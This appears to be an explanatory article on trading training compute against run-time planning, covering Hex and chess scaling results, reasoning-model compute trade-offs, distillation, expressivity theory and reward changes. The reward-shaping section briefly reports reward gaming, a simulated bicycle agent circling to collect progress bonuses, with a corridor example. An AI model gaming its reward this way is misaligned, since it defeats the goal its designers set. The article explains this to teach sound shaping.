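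Jones used AlphaZero, in which a network proposes moves, a tree search improves on them, and the network learns from games that the improved player plays against itself. He trained about 200 models on boards from 3×3 to 9×9, with networks ranging from one layer of one neuron to eight layers of 1,024 neurons. He saved 2,800 copies at intervals and played them against each other to give each an Elo rating. The difference between two ratings predicts who will win. He set the top of the scale with a program that plays perfectly on these boards.

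Training and the main tests used search trees of 64 nodes. To measure how training compute trades off against test-time compute, Jones tested players trained on the 9×9 board with search trees of 1 to 512 nodes. Ten times more training compute cut the test-time compute needed to reach a given rating by a factor of about fifteen.

More training can replace search until the tree has only one node, at which point the network produces its output without looking ahead. For a network of fixed size, going from 512 nodes to one takes about 2.3 fifteenfold reductions, which corresponds to roughly 200 times more training.

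The result surprised Jones, who had expected that improving play at test time would take much less compute than improving it through training. His explanation is that a search only has to find a good answer for one case, while training has to improve the answers over the whole distribution of cases. The extra training takes more compute than one search, but every later game benefits from it, so whether it saves compute overall depends heavily on how many games are played.

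Jones's rate also makes it possible to work out the cheapest mixture. Let $T$ be the training compute, $I$ the run-time compute per game and $n$ the number of games. If tenfold training saves a factor of fifteen, then $I$ is proportional to $T^{-1.18}$, so 1% more training reduces the run-time compute by about 1.18%. More training is worthwhile as long as $0.01\,T$ is less than $0.0118\,nI$. The total is therefore lowest when

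$$T \approx 1.18\, nI$$

At this rate, the player that reaches a given strength with the least total compute uses slightly more in training than in all its later games combined. If the number of games rises a hundredfold, the best amount of training rises about eightfold and the search per game falls to about a twelfth.

The exponent comes from one game with simple rules. Jones trained and tested each agent on the same game and board, so the figures exclude any compute needed to adapt to new tasks. AlphaZero's training compute also already includes a great many searches, because it searches at every step of self-play.

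### More training or longer reasoning

Developers of language models face the same choice. A *reasoning model* is a language model trained to write a long chain of thought before it answers. Its developers can improve its answers with more reinforcement learning or by letting it write more tokens (words or pieces of words) for each question.

In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* (November 2025), Ord used OpenAI's published charts to estimate how much more reinforcement learning is needed to match the gain from a given increase in inference compute. On a set of competition mathematics problems, OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, went from about 20% to about 80% correct with 100 times more inference compute, but only from about 33% to 66% with 100 times more reinforcement learning. Both trends were roughly straight lines on a logarithmic scale, so Ord concluded that going from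 20% to 80% would require 10,000 times more reinforcement learning. He checked this against the training curve of o1's successor, o3, which rose from about 26% to 88% over a ten-thousandfold increase.

By this estimate, ten times more reinforcement learning improves performance about as much as three times more inference. A developer would need 10,000 times more reinforcement learning to cut inference compute a hundredfold, compared with about 50 times more training at Jones's rate for Hex.

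Even an exchange rate this poor can be worth accepting if enough people use the model. Repeating the calculation for Hex with Ord's rate gives $T \approx 0.5\,nI$, so extra reinforcement learning lowers total compute until reinforcement learning uses about half as much compute as all run-time use. Early increases added little to total training compute because developers started with so little reinforcement learning. In Ord's example, it grows from 1% to 10% of the compute used in *pretraining*, the first and largest stage, in which a model learns to predict text. Total training compute then rises by only about a tenth, while the model needs a third as many tokens per answer. Once reinforcement learning uses as much compute as pretraining, another tenfold increase multiplies total training compute by 5.5. Ord argues that further gains will therefore come mainly from longer reasoning, which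 costs money at every use.

Epoch AI, in *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), accepted that inference is often the more efficient place to add compute but doubted the figure of 10,000. Ord estimated his slopes from a few points on a company's charts, and better training algorithms could change those slopes. In one comparison of reinforcement learning methods, at much smaller scales, the better method improved more than twice as steeply as the other. Epoch AI also pointed out that Ord's estimate mostly covers longer reasoning and leaves out methods such as best-of-n sampling, so the returns to inference may be even higher than he suggests. The direction of Ord's result therefore seems more certain than the figure of 10,000.

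Run-time costs can also rise because models take on larger tasks. Redwood Research, in *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*, points out that if a model writes more tokens to do work that would also take a person longer, its cost as a share of the human cost may stay the same. Redwood Research suspects that this was the main pattern in 2025, but its charts use invented data to illustrate the idea. A break-even calculation has to keep the task fixed, since otherwise larger problems would raise $c_{\text{plan}}$.

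Training and search can also support each other. In *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026) looked for the best combination of model size, amount of training text and number of samples per question. Training a model with $N$ parameters on $D$ tokens takes about $6ND$ operations, and producing one token in each of $k$ samples takes about $2Nk$. A smaller model can therefore train on more text and draw more samples with the same training and run-time compute. The usual recipe, named after the language model Chinchilla, is to train on about 20 tokens per parameter, without accounting for run-time compute.

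Roberts and colleagues compared small models trained far beyond this ratio with models close to it. Their run-time budget allowed one sample from a model with 901 million parameters or 27 from a model with 37 million. On simple multi-step arithmetic problems, the small model produced a correct answer for 57.9% of questions, compared with 18.4% for the large one. Small models trained for longer scored higher on all eight tasks, though on one set of school science questions the rates were only 0.14% and 0.07%.

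A question counted as solved if any of the samples was correct, so the advantage is useful only where somebody can recognise a correct answer. All the models had fewer than a billion parameters, far fewer than leading commercial systems. But developers had already moved in this direction to make each query cheaper. Meta trained Llama-2-7B on 2 trillion tokens, about 290 per parameter.

### Distilling long reasoning into short answers

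A developer can use long reasoning that a model has already generated as training data. In *distillation*, one model learns to imitate the output of another. A small model that learns to write the same chain of thought as a large one uses less compute per token. A model can also save compute by learning to reach the same answer with a shorter chain of thought. In the extreme case it gives the answer at once, and a fully amortised prediction replaces the search that the first model wrote out.

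A learned policy must still produce the answer, which limits how much computation it can save. Redwood Research notes that a mathematics problem with a numerical answer could in principle take a single token, whereas a software project takes at least as many tokens as a concise version of the code. Similarly, a one-node tree in Hex involves no search, only the computation needed to produce the network's output.

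In *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, Ward, Gould and Woodruff tested 14 models on 43 benchmarks to measure how much reasoning they could do without writing any of it down before answering. They measured each question's difficulty by having an older reasoning model, o3-mini, attempt it eight times and taking the smallest number of reasoning tokens in any successful attempt. GPT-5.5, the strongest model tested, correctly answered half of the questions at a difficulty of about 1,500 tokens. For GPT-3, released in 2020, the figure was about one token, according to *Think Fast* (2026), the full paper on the experiment.

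Ward and colleagues estimate that this token figure doubles every 437 days. They also measured difficulty by how long the questions take people. On that measure, GPT-5.5 reaches about three minutes, with an estimated doubling time of 373 days. The three-minute estimate is very uncertain, with a 95% interval from 0.8 to 62 minutes in *Think Fast*. One reason is that some tasks, such as reading and judging a long record, take people a long time but suit a language model well. Some of the questions also test factual recall, so a correct answer does not always replace reasoning.

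The result shows that newer models can work out internally what an older one had to write out. It does not show how much training compute is needed to replace a given amount of written reasoning, because Ward and colleagues did not measure the training compute behind the improvement, and the models differ in size as well as training. Written reasoning has also improved faster. Ward and colleagues cite an earlier estimate of 182 days per doubling for software tasks in which models could write as they worked. The tasks differ, so the two rates are only roughly comparable, but there is no sign that direct answers are catching up with long reasoning on the hardest problems.

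Prices show a similar shift from run time to training. Epoch AI reports that in April 2025, o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to solve roughly 27% of FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems. In December, GPT-5.2 reached the same score with about 5 million. The cost fell only about threefold because the newer model's tokens were more expensive. Across tasks, Epoch AI estimates that the cost of a fixed level of ability falls by a factor of very roughly five to ten each year. Distillation, more concise reasoning, faster software and better chips all contribute, so these figures cannot show how much of the saving comes from distillation.

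Falling prices also affect the decision to train a policy. If the cost of a reasoning model's answer drops to a fifth within a year, a specialised policy trained to replace that model saves much less per use than its developers expected, and it needs about five times as many uses to break even. The developers may do better to wait unless they can break even within months.

Answers that take less compute may also be worse in ways that benchmarks don't measure. Epoch AI finds that heavily distilled models seem more brittle and do disproportionately well on benchmarks. It expects models below some size to lack strong general abilities, however developers distil them. In the break-even formula, brittleness adds to the loss $\ell$.

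## How close a learned policy comes to a planner

A learned policy can replace a planner only if its answers are nearly as good. In the corridor, the two give identical answers, because a table with five rows holds the whole optimal policy. In a larger problem, the optimal policy may be too complicated for any network of reasonable size to represent. Even if a suitable network exists, training may not find it.

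### Simple worlds with complicated policies

In *On the Expressivity of Neural Networks for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Dong, Luo and Ma (2019) built a task in which the world is simple but the optimal policy is far from simple.

The state is a number between 0 and 1 written in binary, such as 0.10110. At each move the digits shift one place to the left and the first one drops off. The agent gets a reward of about 1 whenever the first digit is 1. Action 0 has no further effect. Action 1 reduces the reward very slightly and adds $2^{-H}$ to the new state, which, ignoring carries, flips the digit that has just arrived in place $H$. Here $H = 1/(1-\gamma)$, roughly the number of moves over which rewards still count.

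The agent can't change the digits near the front, so it should look at the digit in place $H+1$. If that digit is a 1, the agent should leave it alone with action 0. If it is a 0, the agent should flip it with action 1 and collect the reward $H$ moves later.

The world model is small, since a graph of the next state against the present one has at most three straight pieces for each action. The optimal policy, as a function of the present state, switches back and forth between the actions and has $2^{H+1}$ pieces, where $H = 1/(1-\gamma)$ and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. That is 2,048 pieces for $\gamma = 0.9$ and about $2.5 \times 10^{30}$ for $\gamma = 0.99$.

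Dong and colleagues prove that any policy that earns at least 92% of the optimal return needs a number of pieces that grows exponentially with $H$. A network with a fixed number of layers would therefore need a width that grows exponentially with $H$ to represent such a policy.

Planning helps because the planner only has to store the simple world model. If it looks $k$ steps ahead and then uses a learned $Q$, that $Q$ needs only $2^{H-k+1}$ pieces. Each extra step of look-ahead halves the number of pieces in $Q$ but doubles the number of action sequences a naive planner must try.

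The proof depends on the network's depth and on how its input is encoded. A network with about $H$ layers could represent the policy, although Dong and colleagues found such networks hard to train even on a toy problem. If the network received the binary digits separately, the optimal policy would only have to output the opposite of one of them.

Dong and colleagues generated 1,000 random tasks whose world models had at most four pieces per action. In 8.6% of them, the optimal policy had more than 100 pieces. With a generator designed to produce more fluctuation, 68.7% of the optimal policies had more than 1,000 pieces. On one such task, deep Q-learning with 16,384 hidden neurons and a million episodes did not get close to the optimal return, but adding a three-step search at run time did.

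It is much less clear that realistic tasks have this property. Dong and colleagues looked for it in simulated humanoids, robot arms and a robot hand that turns a cube, and found that a large enough network could handle every task they tested. Adding a planner sped up learning but no longer improved the result once the network had trained for long enough.

### Ranking the model, the policy and the value function

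Counting straight pieces works only for some functions. *On Representation Complexity of Model-based and Model-free Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Huang and Russell, 2023) uses a more general measure, the size of the circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates that computes a function. The circuit's depth (the longest path from input to output) must stay fixed as the input grows. A function counts as simple if such a circuit can compute it with a number of gates that grows only polynomially with the size of the input. One pass through a network without recurrence also has a fixed depth.

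Their introductory example amounts to a row of lamps. Each move toggles two lamps of the agent's choice, and the agent gets a reward when all the lamps are off. The world model is simple, since it only has to flip two entries. But the number of lit lamps always changes by two or not at all, so an odd number can never become zero. Determining whether a state has any value therefore requires computing whether the number of lit lamps is even. Computer scientists proved in the 1980s that no small circuit of fixed depth can do this.

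An optimal policy can be simple even when the value function is complicated. For the lamps, the optimal policy is to switch off the first two lit lamps. If the number of lit lamps is odd, every move is equally useless, so the policy doesn't need to compute whether the task is possible.

*Rethinking Model-based, Policy-based, and Value-based Reinforcement Learning* (Feng and Zhong, 2023) analyses policies, which Zhu and colleagues did not. In one of its tasks, the state contains a logical formula with many true-or-false variables. On the first move the agent can give up and receive 0.5. If it continues, it sets the variables one at a time and receives 1 if the formula is true and 0 if it is false. The world model only has to set variables and check a finished assignment. But the right first move depends on whether any assignment makes the formula true. This is the satisfiability problem, a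 standard example of an *NP-complete* problem. Nobody knows a method that solves all such problems in polynomial time, and most computer scientists believe none exists.

In another of their tasks, the agent evaluates a circuit gate by gate and gets a reward if the final output is 1. The policy is simple because the agent only has to pick gates whose inputs are already available. The value of the starting state is the output of the whole circuit, and computing that is *P-complete*. Such problems can be solved in polynomial time, but probably can't be split into many short calculations run in parallel.

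| Task | World model | Optimal policy | Optimal value function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row of lamps | simple | simple | not simple |
| Satisfying a formula | simple | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| Evaluating a circuit | simple | simple | P-complete |

Feng and Zhong conclude that the world model may be the easiest to represent, followed by the policy and then the value function. They prove this ordering only for tasks constructed for the purpose, and it can fail elsewhere. Dong and colleagues point out that a world may contain many complicated details that don't affect the reward, in which case the world model is the hardest of the three to represent.

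The results also rest on different assumptions. The lamp result needs no unproved conjecture, but the difficulty it shows is slight, since a somewhat deeper circuit can easily tell odd from even. Feng and Zhong make a similar criticism of the wider class of tasks that Zhu and colleagues study, because an ordinary network with a fixed number of layers can represent the value functions of those tasks. Feng and Zhong's own tasks show a much larger difference, but the conclusion that fixed-depth networks of polynomial size cannot represent the hard functions depends on conjectures such as $\mathrm{P} \neq \mathrm{NP}$ and $\mathrm{TC}^0 \neq \mathrm{P}$, which are widely believed but unproved. $\mathrm{TC}^0$ is the class of functions that small fixed-depth circuits can compute if they also have gates that take a majority vote.

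A small world model also doesn't make planning quick. A planner given the formula still has to search for an assignment, and every known method takes exponential time in the worst case. These theorems compare how much a system would have to store, so they don't show that a planner beats a policy with the same amount of computation at run time.

Zhu and colleagues looked for the same pattern in five standard simulated control tasks. They trained small networks, with two hidden layers of 32 neurons, to reproduce the transitions, the rewards and the optimal $Q$. The error was much larger for $Q$ in every task. However, the "optimal" $Q$ was the output of a learning algorithm, and results from networks this small are weak evidence about what a large one can represent.

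### ChessBench

Chess is a good test of how close a learned policy comes to a planner because it has simple rules, an enormous number of positions and very strong planners. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) tried to train a network to reproduce the judgements of Stockfish 16, then the strongest chess engine, without any search at run time.

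ChessBench draws on 10 million games from the website Lichess, which contain about 530 million distinct positions. For each position, the chess engine Stockfish spent 50 milliseconds on each legal move and estimated the chance of winning after it. This produced 15.3 billion estimates, called action values, and took the equivalent of 8,864 days on a single machine. The network would have to play more than about 530 million moves to save as much computation as this labelling used.

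The largest network is a transformer, the type of network used in language models, with 270 million parameters. It takes a text description of the board and one candidate move, and outputs a probability for each of 128 equal ranges of winning chance. To choose a move, the program runs the network once for every legal move and picks the move with the highest average winning chance. The corridor robot that stores the two $Q^*$ columns uses the same method, but with a table instead of a network.

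Memorisation can't explain much of the network's play. Only 14.7% of the positions in the test games also occurred in the training data, and most of those were from the opening. In a separate set of 10,000 chess puzzles, the overlap was 1.33%. The network solved 95.4% of these puzzles, where a puzzle counted as solved only if it found every move of the solution.

Ruoss and colleagues then held a tournament, with 400 games between each pair of players, that included AlphaZero and Leela Chess Zero with and without search. A *policy network* outputs a probability for each move, and the program plays the most probable one. A *value network* rates positions, so the program uses the rules to find the position after each legal move and plays the move that leads to the best-rated one. A *simulation* is one pass down the search tree.

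| Player | Rating | Average time per move (ms) |
|---|---|---|
| ChessBench network, 9 million parameters | 2025 | 15 |
| ChessBench network, 136 million | 2259 | 32 |
| ChessBench network, 270 million | 2299 | 57 |
| AlphaZero, policy network only | 1777 | 5 |
| AlphaZero, value network only | 1992 | 127 |
| AlphaZero, 400 simulations | 2470 | 293 |
| Leela, policy network only | 2292 | 4 |
| Leela, value network only | 2418 | 117 |
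| Leela, 400 simulations | 2858 | 116 |
| Stockfish, 50 ms for each legal move (source of the labels) | 2711 | 1,525 |
| Stockfish, 1.5 s for each position | 2935 | 1,501 |

The largest ChessBench network is rated 412 Elo points below the engine that labelled its data. By the standard Elo formula, it would score about 8.5% of the points in a match against that engine, but it is about 27 times faster.

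The ChessBench network compares less favourably with Leela. Leela with 400 simulations takes about twice as long as the ChessBench network and is 559 points stronger, while Leela's policy network alone is as strong as the ChessBench network and more than ten times faster. Ruoss and colleagues acknowledge that their models are too slow for practical use and would do badly in computer tournaments that limit computation. They wanted to find out whether a network could approximate Stockfish, not to build the best engine.

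Leela's results show the value of search most directly. Using its value network to rate the position after every legal move takes Leela as long as a search of 400 simulations, because the program runs the network on one position at a time. The search plays 440 points stronger in the same time because it spends most of its effort on promising moves. For a similar reason, Stockfish plays better when it can divide 1.5 seconds freely among the legal moves than when it uses the labelling method, which spends 50 milliseconds on every move, including hopeless ones.

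### Why the network doesn't match its source

A larger network helps, but with diminishing returns. Going from 9 to 136 million parameters added 234 points, and doubling the size from there added only 40. In tests on a small network, giving Stockfish ten times longer for each label made no real difference to the puzzle score, so label quality was not limiting that network.

The kind of training label mattered more. Ruoss and colleagues trained three chess networks on the same number of examples. One learned action values, another learned the values of positions, and the third learned only which move Stockfish preferred. The first two were about equally strong, and both were roughly 250 Elo points stronger than the third. A label that gives only the best move omits how much better it is than the others, and whether the others are playable or disastrous.

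The training distribution had an even larger effect. The small network solved 83% of the puzzles when it trained on each distinct position equally often, and 50% when it trained on positions as often as they occur in human games. Openings repeat so often in human games that much of the training at those frequencies is spent on a few common positions.

Chess masters who reviewed the largest network's games found that it attacked boldly and often sacrificed pieces. Most of its losses to other programs resulted from a single tactical mistake, which the opponent found by search and exploited. A policy can therefore be right about nearly every move and still lose.

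The network also sometimes fails to win from winning positions. Stockfish reports a forced checkmate as a number of moves, and Ruoss and colleagues converted all of these to a winning chance of 100%. A mate in three and a mate in five therefore have the same label. The program doesn't store a plan between moves, so it may start on one winning line, switch to another and make no progress until it draws or blunders. With a discount factor of 1, the corridor robot could wander in the same way.

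The network did not always follow one winning line to the end, as a planner would have. Ruoss and colleagues fixed this on Lichess by using a planner, Stockfish, to choose among the network's top five moves when the network gave all five a win probability above 99% and Stockfish's evaluation agreed. They added another rule for draws by repetition, because the network's input does not include the earlier positions of the game.

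### The rating of 2895 against humans

The most quoted figure from this work is a grandmaster-level rating of 2895, which the largest network earned in 174 fast games against humans on Lichess. Its rating against other programs on the site was 2299.

A rating describes results within one group of players. Most people on Lichess rarely play programs, so few games link the two groups, and a rating of 2500 may reflect a different strength in each. Ruoss and colleagues suggest two further reasons why the network's rating differs between the groups. People usually resign lost positions, so the network doesn't have to finish winning them, while programs play on. Programs may also exploit its tactical mistakes more reliably.

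It would therefore be wrong to set 2895 beside Stockfish's 2711 and conclude that the network had overtaken the engine it learned from. The tournament played both under the same conditions, and there the network was clearly weaker. (The tournament scale is itself anchored to the 2299 that the largest network scored against programs on Lichess.)

### Later chess networks

Networks that play without search have improved since then. *Chessformer* (2026) describes a transformer with 191 million parameters that learned from Leela and has a design adapted to the board's geometry. Ruoss and colleagues report that earlier networks in this family played better than their own network of similar size and used less computation. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) describes another of Leela's networks as playing at grandmaster level using its policy alone, but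 the only match it reports is a 5–0 win over a human rated above 2100, well below grandmaster strength.

These networks are hard to compare across papers because each paper uses its own rating scale. *CHSM8* (2026), a study of a network that plays in a requested style, rated the ChessBench networks again and put the largest at 2505 and the middle one at 2584, which reverses their order in the original tournament. Comparing one system with and without search on the same scale is more reliable. In the same study, a program called ChessLFM gained about 310 points from its own search and took about 30 times longer per move.

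The gain from search can be far larger when the search is deep. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) reports a rating of 1,658 for a network's policy alone and 3,251 for the same network with 100,000 searches per move, which took less than five seconds on a consumer graphics card. The last tenfold increase in search added only 137 points. A much smaller network trained to imitate the first reached 2,873 with 100,000 searches. This was weaker than the original network with 10,000, so a good network still matters when search is plentiful.

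Bare policy networks have low ratings partly because their developers trained them to guide a search. *Beyond Search-Imitation* (2026) points out that a network trained on games played with search meets different positions when it plays without search, because its weaker moves lead to them. The paper proposes training the network on games it plays against itself without search, so that it learns from the positions it will face.

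None of these results shows a network alone matching the best engines with search. Leela's developers put the new *Chessformer* network into their full engine, which uses search, and the engine then finished ahead of Stockfish in several leading computer chess tournaments.

### Training a network on its own searches

ChessBench used a fixed planner to train a network, and Ruoss and colleagues think that such a network is unlikely to become much better than its source. AlphaZero has no such fixed limit, because its planner uses the network and improves along with it. One round of its training works like this:

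1. The network receives a position and outputs a probability for each move and an estimate $v$ of the game's result.
2. A tree search starts from that position. Each simulation goes down the tree, preferring moves that the network considers probable, that have led to good estimates so far, and that earlier simulations have seldom tried. When it reaches a new position, the network evaluates it, and the program adds the estimate to the averages of all the moves that led there.
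3. After a few hundred simulations, the program counts how often the search tried each move from the starting position. These counts become an improved policy.
4. The program chooses a move from the improved policy and repeats the search in the next position, playing both sides until the game ends with a result $z$, such as 1 for a win and −1 for a loss.
5. Training adjusts the network so that its move probabilities come closer to the improved policy and its estimate $v$ comes closer to $z$. The next round uses the adjusted network.

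Neumann and Gros (2024), in *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law*, give the formula for the third step:

$$\pi(s,a) = \frac{N(s,a)^{1/T}}{\sum_b N(s,b)^{1/T}}$$

Here $N(s,a)$ is the number of times the search tried action $a$ in state $s$, and the sum runs over all available actions $b$. The temperature $T$ controls how strongly the policy favours the most visited action. The policy always plays that action when $T$ is close to 0, and plays at random when $T$ is very high.

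Suppose the network gives three moves probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%. The search runs 100 simulations, which show that the first move loses a piece, so it tries the moves 20, 70 and 10 times. With $T = 1$ the improved policy is 20%, 70% and 10%, and training shifts the network's probabilities towards these. Next time the network is more likely to propose the second move at once, and the search can use its simulations to look deeper. Setting $T = 0.5$ squares the counts before converting them to probabilities, which gives the second move about 91%.

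The general name for this scheme is *expert iteration*, with the search as the expert and the network as its apprentice. Each round amortises the search by training the network to predict its results faster than the search can produce them, and the next search starts from those predictions. The new information comes from the rules of the game, which act as a perfect world model, and from the final results, which show whether the estimates were right. Without an accurate model or a clear result, the search could repeat the network's errors, and training would then reinforce them.

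The finished player normally keeps both the learned policy and the planner. One reason this works well, according to Millidge and colleagues, is that an answer computed at run time has to be accurate only around the current state, so it can use rougher approximations than a policy that must be accurate in every state.

Neumann and Gros found evidence that, in Connect Four, learned estimates are worst in the kind of position where search takes the least computation. They trained AlphaZero on the game and checked its estimates against a program that solves positions exactly. The network was most accurate on the positions that came up most often, which were mostly early ones, and its errors grew as positions became rarer. The solver took longest on the common early positions, because so many continuations follow from them, and its solving time fell exponentially as positions became rarer.

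## Why a policy fits one reward function

The tests in Hex and chess kept the reward function fixed, so they measured how well a policy does the job its developers trained it for. Changing the reward function is a much harder test, and the corridor robot with the table failed it when its owner switched to reward B.

An optimal policy for a reward function $r$ chooses, in every state,

$$\pi_r(s) \in \arg\max_a Q^*_r(s,a)$$

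where $Q^*_r$ is the optimal action value under $r$. Computing $Q^*_r$ takes both the reward function and the transition probabilities. The finished policy contains neither of them, only the winning action for each state. If the owner replaces $r$ with a new reward function $r'$, an agent that starts in state $s$ and keeps its old policy loses

$$V^*_{r'}(s) - V^{\pi_r}_{r'}(s)$$

Here $V^*_{r'}(s)$ is the best return available under the new reward function, and $V^{\pi_r}_{r'}(s)$ is the old policy's return under it. For the robot that learned to go left under reward A, the loss in cell 3 under reward B is 0.81 − 0 = 0.81, the entire return available there.

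### What a policy leaves out

Many tasks share the same optimal policy, so in general the robot can't work backwards from its policy to reward A and the layout of the corridor, and then plan for reward B.

Suppose reward A also gave $x$ for entering cell 6. From cell 5, a robot could either get $x$ immediately or walk to cell 0 for a discounted reward of $0.9^4$, or about 0.656. "Always go left" therefore stays optimal for every $x$ up to 0.656. It is also optimal if all rewards are zero, since every policy is optimal then. The policy is just as uninformative about the dynamics, since going left would still be best if each step to the left covered two cells, or if the motor failed half the time. The policy only specifies left or right for each of the five cells, not where a move leads.

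The table with the two $Q^*$ columns holds more. Rearranging the Bellman equation gives

$$R(s,a) = Q^*(s,a) - \gamma \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\, V^*(s')$$

For left in cell 3, this is $0.81 - 0.9 \times 0.9 = 0$, and for left in cell 1 it is $1 - 0 = 1$, so the robot can recover reward A exactly. But the calculation requires the transition probabilities, and a robot that has those and reward B can plan for reward B directly.

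Researchers who try to infer people's goals from their behaviour face the same ambiguity. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) lists, for several kinds of data, the changes to a reward function that leave the data unchanged. Observing behaviour in several tasks narrows down the possible reward functions, and so does prior knowledge. For example, an owner who knows that the robot trained on either A or B can tell which one from the policy "always go left".

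### Reward changes that do no harm

Some changes to the reward function leave the old policy optimal. The simplest is to multiply every reward by the same positive number. This multiplies every return by that number too, so the best action stays the best.

Adding the same number to every reward is less safe, because it can change the optimal policy if the task ends. If the task never ends, all returns rise equally and the optimal policy stays the same. The corridor task ends when the robot enters cell 0. If every move gave an extra reward of 0.2, a robot in cell 1 would get a return of 1.2 by entering cell 0, or $0.2/(1-0.9) = 2$ by wandering forever, so the optimal policy would be never to enter cell 0.

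An agent that receives nothing until it reaches a distant goal learns slowly, so developers often add small rewards for progress, a technique called *reward shaping*. The agent can easily learn to collect these rewards without reaching the goal. In 1998, Randløv and Alstrøm trained an agent to ride a simulated bicycle and rewarded it for moving towards its destination. The agent learned to ride in circles, collecting the bonus on every lap. The same thing can happen in the corridor. With a bonus of 0.3 for each step to the left, a robot in cell 1 gets 1.3 for entering cell 0, but about 1.42 for stepping back and forth between cells 1 and 2 forever.

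Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, identified a form of shaping that avoids this. The designer assigns each state a number $\Phi(s)$, its *potential*, and adds

$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

to the reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$. A move to a state of higher potential earns a bonus, and moving back costs the agent what it gained, after discounting. Over an episode that starts in $s_0$, the discounted extras cancel one another almost entirely:

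$$\big[\gamma\Phi(s_1) - \Phi(s_0)\big] + \gamma\big[\gamma\Phi(s_2) - \Phi(s_1)\big] + \dots = -\Phi(s_0)$$

provided that the potential is 0 once the episode has ended. The remainder depends only on where the agent started, so it is the same for every policy and can't change which policy is best.

A good potential makes the task much easier to learn. If the designer uses the optimal values for reward A as the potential, each correct step in the corridor gives a reward of exactly 0 and each wrong step gives a negative reward. Going right from cell 3, for instance, gives $0.9 \times 0.729 - 0.81 \approx -0.15$. The robot could then choose correctly by looking only at its next reward.

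Ng and colleagues also proved a partial converse. If the designer knows nothing about the dynamics, potential-based shaping is the only kind of added reward guaranteed to preserve the optimal policy. According to *Reward Shaping*, a set of course notes, the proof assumes that the transition dynamics are "complete", and later work reached a similar result from weaker assumptions. For a known task, more changes are harmless, such as the payment of up to 0.656 at cell 6. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* describes all such changes for each task.

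When the reward function changes only slightly, the loss from keeping the old policy is limited. If no reward changes by more than $\varepsilon$, no policy's value changes by more than $\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$. The old policy can lose that much and the new best policy can gain that much, so the loss is at most $2\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$, or $20\varepsilon$ with a discount factor of 0.9. This bound is useful for small adjustments to a reward function, but not when the new function rewards something else. For example, rewards A and B differ by 1, which gives a bound of 20 in a task where the maximum return is 1.

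### Changed rewards, changed dynamics and unfamiliar states

A policy can also fail when the reward function stays the same, so it is important to know what has changed.

| What changes | Example in the corridor | Planner | Table learned for reward A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward function | Reward B replaces reward A | Uses the same world model with reward B and succeeds | Sends the robot to the wrong end |
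| Dynamics | Someone swaps the motor wires, so that "left" moves the robot right | Fails until it has a corrected world model | Fails until someone corrects it |
| Range of states | The owner adds three cells at the right-hand end | Succeeds if its world model covers the new cells | Has no entry for the new cells |

A planner has a clear advantage only when the reward function changes. If the wires are swapped, both robots walk to cell 6. A planner that learns its world model may recover sooner, because one move is enough to show that its prediction was wrong. In unfamiliar states, performance depends on how well the learned policy or world model generalises.

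### Outcome devaluation in rats

Long before anyone trained neural networks to play games, psychologists used a test called *outcome devaluation* to study the effect of a changed reward function. A rat learns to press a lever for food. Away from the lever, the experimenters then make the food unattractive, for example by letting the rat eat its fill or by pairing the food with illness. They return the rat to the lever and count how often it presses. They deliver no food during this test, so the rat can't learn anything new about the lever. The lever, the cage and the effect of pressing are the same as in training, and only the value of the food has changed.

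After moderate training, rats press less when they no longer want the food, as if they had worked out that pressing leads to it. After much longer training, they keep pressing, like the corridor robot that keeps going left under reward B.

The two kinds of behaviour depend on different parts of the brain. In 2004, Yin and colleagues found that rats with damage to the dorsolateral striatum, a region deep in the brain, learned to press normally but never formed the habit, so devaluation still affected them after long training. Rats with damage to the prefrontal cortex or the dorsomedial striatum, by contrast, ignore devaluation even after brief training.

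Daw, Niv and Dayan (2005), in *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control*, explained these results with two reinforcement learning systems. One looks ahead with a model of the world, and the other relies on stored values. Stored values make decisions computationally simple, while looking ahead uses experience more flexibly and gets more out of a limited amount of it. They proposed that the brain compares how uncertain the two systems are and uses the one that should be more accurate. This fits the effect of training, since stored values based on a handful of rewards are unreliable but become more accurate with practice.

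Failing the test is good evidence that an agent relies on stored responses, but passing it is weaker evidence of planning, because a network that takes the goal as an input could also pass.

### Chess from unfamiliar positions

Chess variants offer a similar test for networks, although most change more than one thing. Chess960, also called Fischer random chess, shuffles the pieces on each player's back row at the start of the game. The goal is still checkmate, so the reward function is the same as in ordinary chess, and the variant tests a network only on unfamiliar states.

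Ruoss and colleagues had their smallest ChessBench network, with 9 million parameters, play other programs on Lichess at Chess960, in which the starting pieces are shuffled. Its rating was 1539, compared with 2054 in ordinary chess. They concluded that the distribution of positions had changed too much for their models to handle. A Chess960 game reaches familiar kinds of position only later, if at all, and by then a player without search may already be losing.

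Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, looked more closely at what carries over. They trained a network with 270 million parameters to predict Stockfish's top-ranked move in the ChessBench positions. Before training, they removed about 2.5 million positions that can arise only after a pawn has turned into another piece, such as positions with three white queens. The network could output illegal moves, so the legality of its moves showed how well it had learned the rules.

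The network's ability to choose legal moves transferred to unfamiliar positions far better than its ability to choose good ones. Every move it chose on familiar positions was legal, as were 97.2% on positions with extra pieces and 96.5% on Chess960 starting positions. Even on boards with up to 15 white knights, which no real game would produce, 90.2% of its moves were legal. Move quality, measured by agreement with Stockfish's first choice, fell much further, from 56.3% on ordinary test positions to 30.5% on those with extra pieces and 2% on the boards full of knights.

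The network's opening moves in Chess960 look habitual. In 695 of 959 shuffled starting positions, it pushed either the c-pawn or the d-pawn two squares. Stockfish, which searched each position afresh, did so in only 267.

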